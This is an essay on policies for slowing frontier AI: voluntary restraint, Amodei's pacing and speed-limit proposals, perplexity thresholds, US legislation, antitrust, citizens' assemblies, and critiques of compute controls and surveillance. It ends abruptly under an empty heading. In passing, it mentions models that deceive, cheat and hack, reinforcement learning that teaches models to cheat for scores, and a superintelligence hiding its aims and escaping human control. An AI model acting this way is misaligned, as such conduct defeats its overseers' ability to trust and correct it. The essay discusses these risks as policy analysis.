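Voluntary restraint and domestic regulation are the mildest ways to slow AI, but they may not slow it enough to matter. A company can slow down on its own, and a regulator can inspect companies in its own country without asking a foreign government. A treaty between rival powers, by contrast, depends on evidence that each side would rather hide.

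Katja Grace's 2022 essay for AI Impacts makes the general case for voluntary restraint and ordinary regulation. Grace thinks people who hear "slow down AI" tend to picture either terrorism or an implausibly perfect global agreement, and so overlook more mundane options. Even without a world government, researchers can refuse to work on risky systems, funders can fund other work, journals can change what they publish, and companies can decide in advance when they will pause a release.

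### What has slowed other technologies

Caution has often held back valuable technologies. Grace's examples include fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Paperwork can also slow research. Grace estimates that ethics and data-protection rules may have taken up more than half the effort of running one harmless survey.

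Countries sometimes adopt the same rule without negotiating it. Genetically altering human embryos might give a country an advantage, yet hardly anyone does it, and China imprisoned a scientist who did. Grace thinks governments could arrive at shared AI rules in a similar way, since they all have reason to fear losing power to systems they cannot control.

Grace also argues that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. AI in 2026 is very different, because some of the world's richest companies are competing to develop it. Grace's examples show that caution can outweigh a profit motive, but few of them involved one this large.

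A company might also do better by slowing down even if its rival does not. In one of Grace's models, the rival spends everything on speed, and AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom if nobody makes it safe. The company's best choice is to spend everything on safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first, because half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival. The numbers are invented, and a rival that ignored the research would gain much less from it, but the model does give a cautious company a good reason to publish its safety methods.

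### The example of nuclear power

Nuclear power shows how far a country can slow an industry without banning it. Its share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5 per cent in 1996 and has since fallen to about 9 per cent. American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. They approved four in 2012, but companies finished only two of them, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. The owners expected to pay about $14 billion for the two, but they paid more than $30 billion and opened them about seven years late.

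Regulation was only one cause of the decline in American reactor building. Utilities had already cancelled many orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast and loans were expensive. Cheap natural gas later made reactors even less attractive. But stricter rules after the accident forced builders to redesign plants during construction, which added to the interest they owed before the plants could earn anything.

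The nuclear slowdown required no surveillance of the public, because inspectors dealt with a few companies and large, visible sites. But it held back safer new designs along with old ones, and utilities burned more coal and gas instead, causing air pollution that killed people. It also had little effect on countries that wanted to build reactors, such as China, which had three in 2000 and now has about 60.

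AI regulators would have to work much faster, because a company can train a new model in months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

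1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside inspectors, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where necessary.
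3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

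The plan quickly won support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation for companies at or near the frontier. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) summarises its five parts in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

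| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a model whenever training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | The government or licensed outsiders test models, with power to block releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies admit outside evaluators with employee-like access |
| Speed limit | Companies wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one |
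| Pacing | Companies may not train or deploy models past certain capability levels unless safety and security have kept up |

This law is mild by the five tests of invasiveness. It applies to a few companies, a court could presumably overturn the regulator's orders, and Congress could repeal it. Evaluators would see a great deal, but mostly of what happens inside the companies.

### How the speed limit would work

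For years, AI companies have used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might one day build its successor, which builds another, with no human involved. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should attempt it. To draw a line between the two, he proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to make future frontier models more capable. An expert agency could extend the wait.

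Researchers could keep working with older models, so development would continue. But improvements from new models could feed back into research only about four to six times a year.

The wait would set a company back further as AI became better at research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, even a company that used no AI for 90 days would lose only about 45 days of progress. If a new model made research ten times faster, it would lose about 81 days. The rule would therefore slow companies most when self-improvement was fastest, which is when Amodei most wants a limit.

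Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also taken several other steps:

- It delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse.
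- It moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Six weeks is a real sacrifice in an industry where, as Parekh reports, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could end them at any time. Anthropic also went public in November, and its shares soon fell below their initial price. That pressure may make it hard for the company to keep giving up time voluntarily.

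### Why Amodei opposes a pause

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects AI to bring enormous benefits. His reasons are partly personal, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

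Amodei hopes that a careful company can influence the rest of the industry. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This "race to the top" works best for a company near the front, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep up but also makes the theory convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead.

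The most important assumption here is that AI can be built safely. If it can, a slower schedule may be enough, but otherwise beating an authoritarian state to superintelligence would gain very little.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects that belief and wants Anthropic to stop. He compares the company to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits would gain only 84 days. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes no progress happens during the waits.

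Häggström supports a strategy called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He answers the usual objection, that competitors would carry on, by arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Politicians would also find it hard to ignore a leading company that gave up its business over the danger. But the company could do this only once, and it would then have no frontier models of its own on which to test safety methods.

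### Perplexity as a limit

A speed limit needs a way to decide which models count as "much stronger". Without one, a company could make many small upgrades and never have to wait.

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

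A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually appeared, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If that probability were one in two, its perplexity would be 2.

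Perplexity has advantages for a regulator. It is a single number that takes little computation, and it improves fairly smoothly as developers use more compute. An inspector could also calculate it on text the company had never seen.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

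In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make it much better at hacking, for example, without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more dangerous. It would also rely more on a kind of training that can teach models to cheat to get a higher score. Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, but a regulator could still use it as one trigger for closer inspection, alongside tests of hacking, biological knowledge and the ability to do AI research.

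### What exists in the United States

Most existing American measures are voluntary, and none of them sets a speed limit.

In July, employees of frontier companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, so it is weak evidence of how fast the signatories think AI should advance.

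On 2 June, Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. On the first day of his second term, he had revoked an order by Joe Biden that placed requirements on developers.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

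1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outsider checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord could make AI safer, but a company could comply fully and still develop AI as fast as before.

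State law goes further in some ways. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", which would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

Several federal proposals are under discussion:

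- **The Great American AI Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft in June, as Congress looked for a national approach.
- **Anthropic's draft bill.** In October, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws.
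- **The Ratepayer Protection Act.** A House committee approved this bill by 52 votes to 0. State regulators would have to consider making large new data centres pay for the electricity infrastructure they need.

Amodei's November outline is stricter than Anthropic's October draft. It would give the government or licensed testers clear powers to block training and let states add their own rules. The outline better reflects what Amodei says he wants, but what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for in 2027 will matter more.

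Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but any strict law would still have to survive a veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute that argues for light rules aimed at core concerns. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The public favours more caution than the president does. In five polls described in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026), between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

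### Companies policing themselves

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but does not accept that he should set the rules. He points out that Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public despite Amodei's worries.

Karpf objects most to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, and they risk heavy fines. Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they sit beside, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's backers pay them the same, they are hardly independent. Karpf compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

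Legislation could address most of these serious objections to a voluntary scheme. A regulator could appoint the evaluators, pay them from a levy on the industry and bar them for several years from working for any company they had inspected. Two hundred evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $80 million a year, which frontier companies could easily afford. Amodei's November plan would make evaluators compulsory, but it needs to be just as clear about who hires and pays them.

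### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to suit itself, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Critics on the left have a similar worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

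Sacks's most specific complaint is about Anthropic's draft bill, which would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argues that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. He has a point, because a thousand H100 chips, worth about $40 million, could reach that threshold in about four months at full speed. California's rule is better because its strictest duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Congress could copy it and raise the compute threshold as frontier models use more compute.

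Sacks has also said that companies don't need anyone's permission to slow down, and Bolt (2026) endorses this argument in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that companies were responsible for making AI safe. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, disagreed and asked for a much bigger federal role, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*. Sacks is right that any company may slow down alone, but one that does may lose customers to a less careful company, so a rule for all of them would be more effective.

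A regulator with its own experts would depend less on the industry's advice. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create a new expert agency instead of stretching laws written for other industries. They compare stretching old laws to making hasty fixes in software, which make later changes harder. Companies could try to capture the new agency too, but the public could hold it accountable more easily than a private agreement among chief executives.

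### Antitrust law

If all the leading companies agreed to delay their next models, they might break the law. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and executives who form a cartel can go to prison for up to ten years. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Antitrust rules have a good purpose, since companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or shut out a new competitor. Congress could allow agreements limited to safety, with a regulator present and the terms made public. Saunders writes that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the companies asked for, but in September House leaders scheduled a vote on data centres' electricity costs instead.

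Antitrust is a stronger objection to a private slowdown than to regulation. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

### Limits that stop at the border

American rules would not slow Chinese companies. Parekh reports that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the rules delayed each new generation of American models by a full 60 to 90 days, and Chinese models were not delayed, that lead would last two to six generations. It would probably last longer, because American research would continue during each delay.

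Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking a safety agreement with it. The two aims may conflict, since China has less reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to keep it behind. The White House has already arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a lasting agreement would probably also need international checks on chips.

One country can hold back for only so long when its rules don't bind developers abroad, but even a short delay can be useful. The United States could use part of its lead to work on safety, since that lead would be worth little if it won the race with a system nobody could control.

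### Who should set the pace

Companies know the most but have the clearest conflict of interest. National governments have more legitimacy, but each may fear that its rivals will gain from its restraint. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments.

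Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, see two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home. Landemore and Tang argue that competitors in both races would prefer to slow down together but need to know that the others are doing so. Evaluators can supply some of the evidence, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators the companies bring in, especially if they judge models by risk limits the companies set. Landemore and Tang therefore want a witness all sides find credible.

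A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who meet with experts and then recommend a policy. Because members aren't promoting a company or running for election, they are harder to capture than a small group of officials. But whoever chooses the experts and writes the questions could still influence the result, and a government might refuse to let its citizens take part freely.

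An assembly would also be the wrong body for some decisions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are poorly suited to finding the technical cause of an incident and may be too slow in an emergency. Engineers and regulators would have to handle both, perhaps under rules an assembly had approved in advance.

An assembly would be better at deciding how much danger people should accept in return for earlier cures and greater wealth. Expertise in machine learning gives no one a special right to decide that for everybody else. But the assembly could not make a company or government obey, so its decision would slow AI only if governments had promised beforehand to enforce it.

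## The case that forced slowing is worse than the risk

Some critics accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but think that giving a government the power to enforce a slowdown could cause a worse one, because an authority strong enough to control the world's compute might never give up that control. Others think slowing AI matters less than preparing society for it.

### Control of compute as permanent power

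*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* is an essay by a specialist in AI computing who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. It responds to people who say the world must choose between a very large risk of extinction and a delay that hardly matters in the long run. The author objects that they ignore how governments would enforce the delay.

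Some proposals would put the world's compute under controls that, the author says, anyone would call draconian in another context. Whoever ran these controls would hold great power, because the controls require strong enforcement and compute is so important. A ruling party could, for example, cut off AI services to its opponents. The author thinks leaders are more likely to abuse the controls while democracy is rapidly weakening, and could use them to stay in power permanently. The resulting dictatorship could be worse than extinction if it involved enough suffering.

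Suppose, to use invented numbers, that strict controls would cut the chance of human extinction by AI from 20 to 10 per cent but add a 4 per cent chance of permanent dictatorship. If dictatorship is as bad as extinction, the controls are worth having, because they remove 10 points of risk and add 4. If it is three times as bad, the 4 points count as 12, and the controls do more harm than good. They would also do more harm than good if the two were equally bad but the original risk was only 3 per cent, because they could then remove at most 3 points while adding 4.

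The author thinks forced slowing would probably add much more risk than it removes, but doesn't estimate either amount. The argument applies mainly to severe controls. The author considers some export controls justifiable, along with some know-your-customer rules, which require sellers to check who their buyers are.

### Why AI chips differ from uranium

People who favour strict controls often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments have monitored for decades without watching the public. The essay argues that the comparison fails because AI chips are themselves a general-purpose technology with countless ordinary uses. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can check that a power company uses it only for electricity without knowing anything about the homes and factories on the grid. The author spent many months looking for a technical way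 to stop only the dangerous uses of AI chips while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

This is a strong objection to rules about how people use AI, but a weaker one to rules about training. An inspector can check whether a data centre is training a huge new model by counting its chips and examining the cables between them, as Scher and Thiergart propose, without seeing any customer's questions. But an AI might explain how to make a bioweapon, and to stop customers from getting that kind of help, someone or something has to examine what they ask.

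### How rival governments would settle disputes

Plan A, with its tracked chips and monitored data centres, would let the United States and China halt each other's AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) calls this only half a deal, because the plan explains how each country could cripple the other's economy but has no procedure for deciding together which kinds of AI to allow.

In a 2031 episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators are fine with this, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and they threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic warns that the two countries could face "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" if they have no procedure for settling such disputes, and points out that international agreements usually exist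 to provide one, as the World Trade Organization does for trade.

Nuclear deterrence at least has a clear trigger, because radar can detect missiles in flight, but the sign of dangerous AI might be a majority opinion among experts who often disagree. A government could also halt its rival's AI for reasons unrelated to that danger. If China thought its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, it might expect to gain an advantage if both sides destroyed each other's compute.

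One of Plan A's authors replied that they would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none. That may be true, but governments would still hesitate to sign one. The critic also doubts that China would want the deal. The critic estimated that China was perhaps eight months behind in AI but led in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Its leaders may not believe they need such an invasive agreement to avoid falling behind.

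### Who could read conversations with AI

The critic's most serious objection is that Plan A's taps on data-centre cables would let governments easily read almost anything people sent to an AI. In the scenario, people use AI for nearly everything, so this would include business plans, engineering designs and election strategies.

The plan offers some privacy through zero data retention, meaning a company does not store what its customers type. But according to the critic, it would limit consumer services with this protection to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Services with partial protection could use another 100 million, and services with none could use 100 billion. Full protection would cover about a millionth of the total, and less than 1 per cent of the compute that exists today. That limit is very low, even though much of the rest would probably run factories and research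 rather than private conversations.

The promise of privacy would also be easy to break. Plan A includes elaborate threats to stop a government from leaving the deal, but the critic found nothing similar to make a government respect privacy. A government could drop that promise and keep the rest of the deal. The plan's author replied that the plan would still work fairly well with much more private computing, which suggests that the limit on it could be far higher.

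Séb Krier, a former UK government official, has a similar worry about state power. He argues that Plan A's checks would catch a government that broke the agreement but would not stop one that abused its new powers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the US government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to. The president can also commandeer companies under the Defense Production Act or use export controls to block a model. On this view, taps would mostly let the public and foreign governments see what the US government already can.

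That is a good answer for training code, which Plan A would publish anyway, but it is much less convincing for private conversations. An AI company can challenge a demand for a customer's records in court, but officials with a tap might not need to ask the company. The taps would be far less worrying if they could report only on training.

### Reform and resilience as an alternative

Other critics would put most of their effort into reforming institutions and helping society withstand and recover from harm, rather than into slowing AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation devoted to this work and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

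Some critics of forced slowing expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity or the internet and rejects the idea that it is like a separate species. If they are right, a leap in AI capability would not transform the world overnight, and governments would have more time to respond than the leap alone suggests.

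Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs quickly but clinical trials take years. They would ask how to make drug testing faster without making it less safe. Some people instead conclude from the delay that AI will change little, while others expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles.

They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, defences have to work even when criminals have capable AI. For example, software companies could fix security flaws before attackers find them, and DNA suppliers could check their customers more carefully. Measures like these do well on the five tests of invasiveness because they protect likely targets without monitoring everyone who uses AI. They would be useful whether or not governments slowed AI.

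Resilience is less reassuring against AI that escapes human control. People usually learn to withstand a danger by surviving smaller versions of it, but a superintelligence that hid its aims might not give them a second chance. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help, partly because expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. But Amodei reports that AI is already greatly speeding up work on its successors, so institutions may have less time to adapt than they hope. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing "can buy valuable time", but they object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

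### The comparison with controlled medicines

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander thinks critics have greatly exaggerated what chip rules would do to freedom. He separates the harm a rule does directly from the harm caused by enforcing it. A ban on cocaine, for example, directly stops people from enjoying cocaine, but enforcing the ban also led to police raids without warning, street searches and violent drug cartels.

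Alexander argues that chip rules would be more like those for the medicine Xanax than the ban on cocaine. Xanax is closely regulated, yet a month's supply costs only $14, and the rules have not turned the United States into a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they belong to larger companies.

Alexander guesses that the rules might raise chip prices by a few per cent. He says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year, so a 5 per cent increase would cancel out about seven weeks of progress.

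He also estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of US industries for how annoying regulation makes them to work in. In a footnote, he says his own estimate was a rise from the 40th to the 75th percentile. A chip expert said from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable said from the 60th to the 97th. These estimates vary widely, so the figure is rough, but even the largest change would mostly affect companies that make, buy or house AI chips.

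The comparison works well for factory inspections but less well for the power to halt chips. A regulator that shuts a Xanax factory causes a shortage of one medicine, whereas a government that halted most AI chips could disrupt much of the economy. Alexander's percentile and the draconian-measures essay could both be right, because the percentile measures the burden on the industry and the essay is about the power of the regulator.

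### The ban on open-weight models

Alexander concedes three substantial drawbacks: much heavier regulation of the chip industry, a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware, and a ban on training new open-weight models. The ban, which would begin after 2030, is the most serious.

Nobody would search home computers for old models, so the ban would not require surveillance. Alexander also thinks open-weight models might disappear anyway. The most recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, and if a leading model cost $10 billion in 2030, a company might not want to give it away. Governments might ban open-weight models that were good at hacking, because nobody can add safeguards to a model once people have downloaded it.

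So far, a few Chinese companies have kept spending heavily on models they give away. In July 2026, Alexander expected open-weight models to become as capable as Claude Fable within 6 to 12 months if trends held. The ban would take away something valuable if companies were still releasing such models in 2030.

Open-weight models let people use AI privately. A law firm can run one on its own computers, so that no AI company sees its clients' secrets. People who never do this still benefit from having the option, much as they do from strong encryption they rarely think about. If no new open-weight models were released and data centres were tapped, nobody could use the best AI without trusting a company and at least one government. The two measures together would reduce privacy far more than either would alone.

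Plan A tries to replace open models with open research. Any company with enough compute could use the published methods to build a similar model. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less confident, because a government could ban new open models without requiring companies to publish their research. It could also order foreign companies not to serve its citizens, and in his experience they always comply. Customers would then have fewer companies to choose from and still could not run a new model themselves.

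### What the January 2026 chip rules require

Alexander lists five strict chip rules that he says the Trump administration quietly enacted in January 2026, to show that people already accept such rules. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), contains something like each of them, but most are narrower than his list suggests.

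| Alexander's summary | Official text |
|---|---|
| Chip makers check who their customers are | Exporters certify that the chips are not for banned users, such as foreign armed forces |
| Chip makers prove that their customers check their own customers | Exporters describe how the buyer screens people who use the chips remotely, and list remote users linked to seven countries and Macau |
| Customers promise not to disclose model weights without telling the government | Buyers that rent out the chips may not pass on weights trained on them to users not named on the licence, unless the Bureau agrees |
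| Chip makers certify the physical security of their customers' customers | Exporters describe the security of the final recipient |
| An outside laboratory tests all the chips | An American laboratory checks every shipment but may test only a sample |

The bigger difference is that these conditions apply only to exports to China and Macau, and only to chips up to roughly the power of Nvidia's H200. An American company buying chips for a data centre in Ohio has no new duties under the rule. The rule also loosened a restriction. Officials used to refuse such exports by default, but they now consider applications case by case if the exporter meets the conditions. JD Supra reports that Trump had agreed to allow these sales in return for a 25 per cent fee for the government.

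The Bureau expected the rule to add only about 100 licence applications a year, so the rule is weak evidence that Americans would tolerate Plan A, which would cover chips at home as well as abroad.

The rule lets exporters sell more than before, so it is poor evidence that controls always grow. But its conditions go well beyond the sale of chips, covering who uses them remotely and what happens to models trained on them. The Bureau put the rule into force the day it was published, without first asking for public comment, and a future administration could tighten it just as quickly.

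### Whether controls spread

The history of bank reporting rules supports the critics' fear that modest controls grow. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, which is over $80,000 in today's money. The threshold stayed the same for more than half a century, so inflation alone extended the rule to transactions worth much less.

In 1998, regulators proposed that banks build a profile of each customer's normal activity and watch for anything unusual. The regulators received more than 250,000 comments, almost all hostile, and withdrew the plan the next year. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required banks to verify new customers' identities, and a 2016 rule brought in much of what the public had rejected. Banks filed about 81,000 reports of suspicious activity in 1997. In 2023, banks and other businesses, including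 casinos and money-transfer companies, filed 4.6 million.

This monitoring has caught little criminal money. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the money criminals laundered. But identity checks at banks did not turn the United States into a dictatorship, and the government has sometimes removed rules. In 2025, it exempted American companies from a recent law requiring them to report their owners.

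Drug control shows how a register can turn into a ban. The Harrison Act of 1914 required people who sold or prescribed opium and cocaine to register, keep records and pay a small tax. Officials soon used it to prosecute doctors who prescribed drugs to keep addicted patients supplied, and in 1919 the Supreme Court ruled that such prescribing was illegal. Enforcement later became much harsher, and the number of people in American prisons and jails for drug offences rose from about 41,000 in 1980 to more than 400,000 in 2019.

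Controls on drugs also spread to harmless products. Since 2006, Americans have had to show identification and sign a logbook to buy cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, because criminals can turn it into methamphetamine. Many states let police search prescription databases without a warrant. The controls on medicines, which Alexander uses as a reassuring example, therefore affect the privacy of ordinary patients.

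Enforcement was harshest when millions of people wanted something illegal that was easy to hide. AI chips are expensive and useful mainly in data centres, so controlling them should not lead to police raids on homes. A downloaded model is much more like an illegal drug, since many people may want one and can hide it on a small disk. Limits on AI are therefore more likely to become harsh if they move from chips to model files or home computers.

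The United States has already both added and removed AI controls. It restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule covering most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it four months later.

In June 2026, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became unavailable after the government issued a new export control against it, according to ChinaTalk, a publication about technology and China. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had reportedly warned the administration about ways to get around the model's safeguards. According to Alexander, the government allowed Anthropic to release the model again only after the company promised stronger protection against hacking and terrorism. The government may have had good reasons, but it used a power over foreign trade to take an American company's product off the market,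 which is the best recent evidence that controls on AI can spread.

One reason for governments to add controls is that people evade the existing ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that an illegal market in chips is growing faster than authorities can contain, and that people will get around any single control. It recommends adding limits on training compute and on access to AI models. The advice may be sound, but it follows the pattern critics fear, in which each failed control leads to another.

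A shocking event can have the same effect. In February 2026, a gunman killed eight people in Canada. Months earlier, OpenAI had banned the killer's account for troubling posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to warn the authorities, and the company decided not to. After the attack, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives to discuss when they should report users to the police. Alexander mentions the case to show that AI companies already monitor conversations, but it also shows how quickly a government can ask for more monitoring after a tragedy.

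### What each side would have to show

To argue that a particular set of rules could lead to permanent dictatorship, critics would have to show which power a leader could abuse and why courts, elections and expiry dates would fail to stop it. Showing that controls often grow is not enough, because banking rules have grown for more than fifty years without ending elections. The argument is much stronger against a power to halt most of a country's chips than against a register of who owns them.

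Those who prefer resilience would also have to show that it could work against AI that deceives people and resists control. They could test this by having capable AI agents attack well-defended computer systems under close supervision. Repeated break-ins would be a strong reason to slow AI while people improved the defences. Critics also need to answer Krueger's warning that waiting could lead to far more surveillance later, once dangerous AI is cheap enough to build at home.

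Supporters of forced slowing would have to build equipment that can check training without exposing conversations, and let hostile experts try to turn it into a spying tool. Their privacy rules should be as hard to abandon as their limits on compute, and could, for example, require courts in several countries to approve any access to a conversation. Governments would also have to vote regularly to keep the controls, and extending them from data centres to home computers should require a new law. Supporters would also have to show, with estimates that people outside the AI safety movement find credible, that their plan would reduce the risk from AI by more than it increased the risk of tyranny.

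## How long hardware limits can work on their own

Limits on AI chips require much less monitoring of people than limits on research. Much of the dispute over how to slow AI therefore depends on how long chip limits would last. Governments could leave researchers alone if chip limits worked for decades, but if they failed after three years, a ten-year delay would require limits on research too.

Chip limits weaken as algorithms improve, because a project with few chips can eventually match a leader that has stopped.

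### The catch-up calculation

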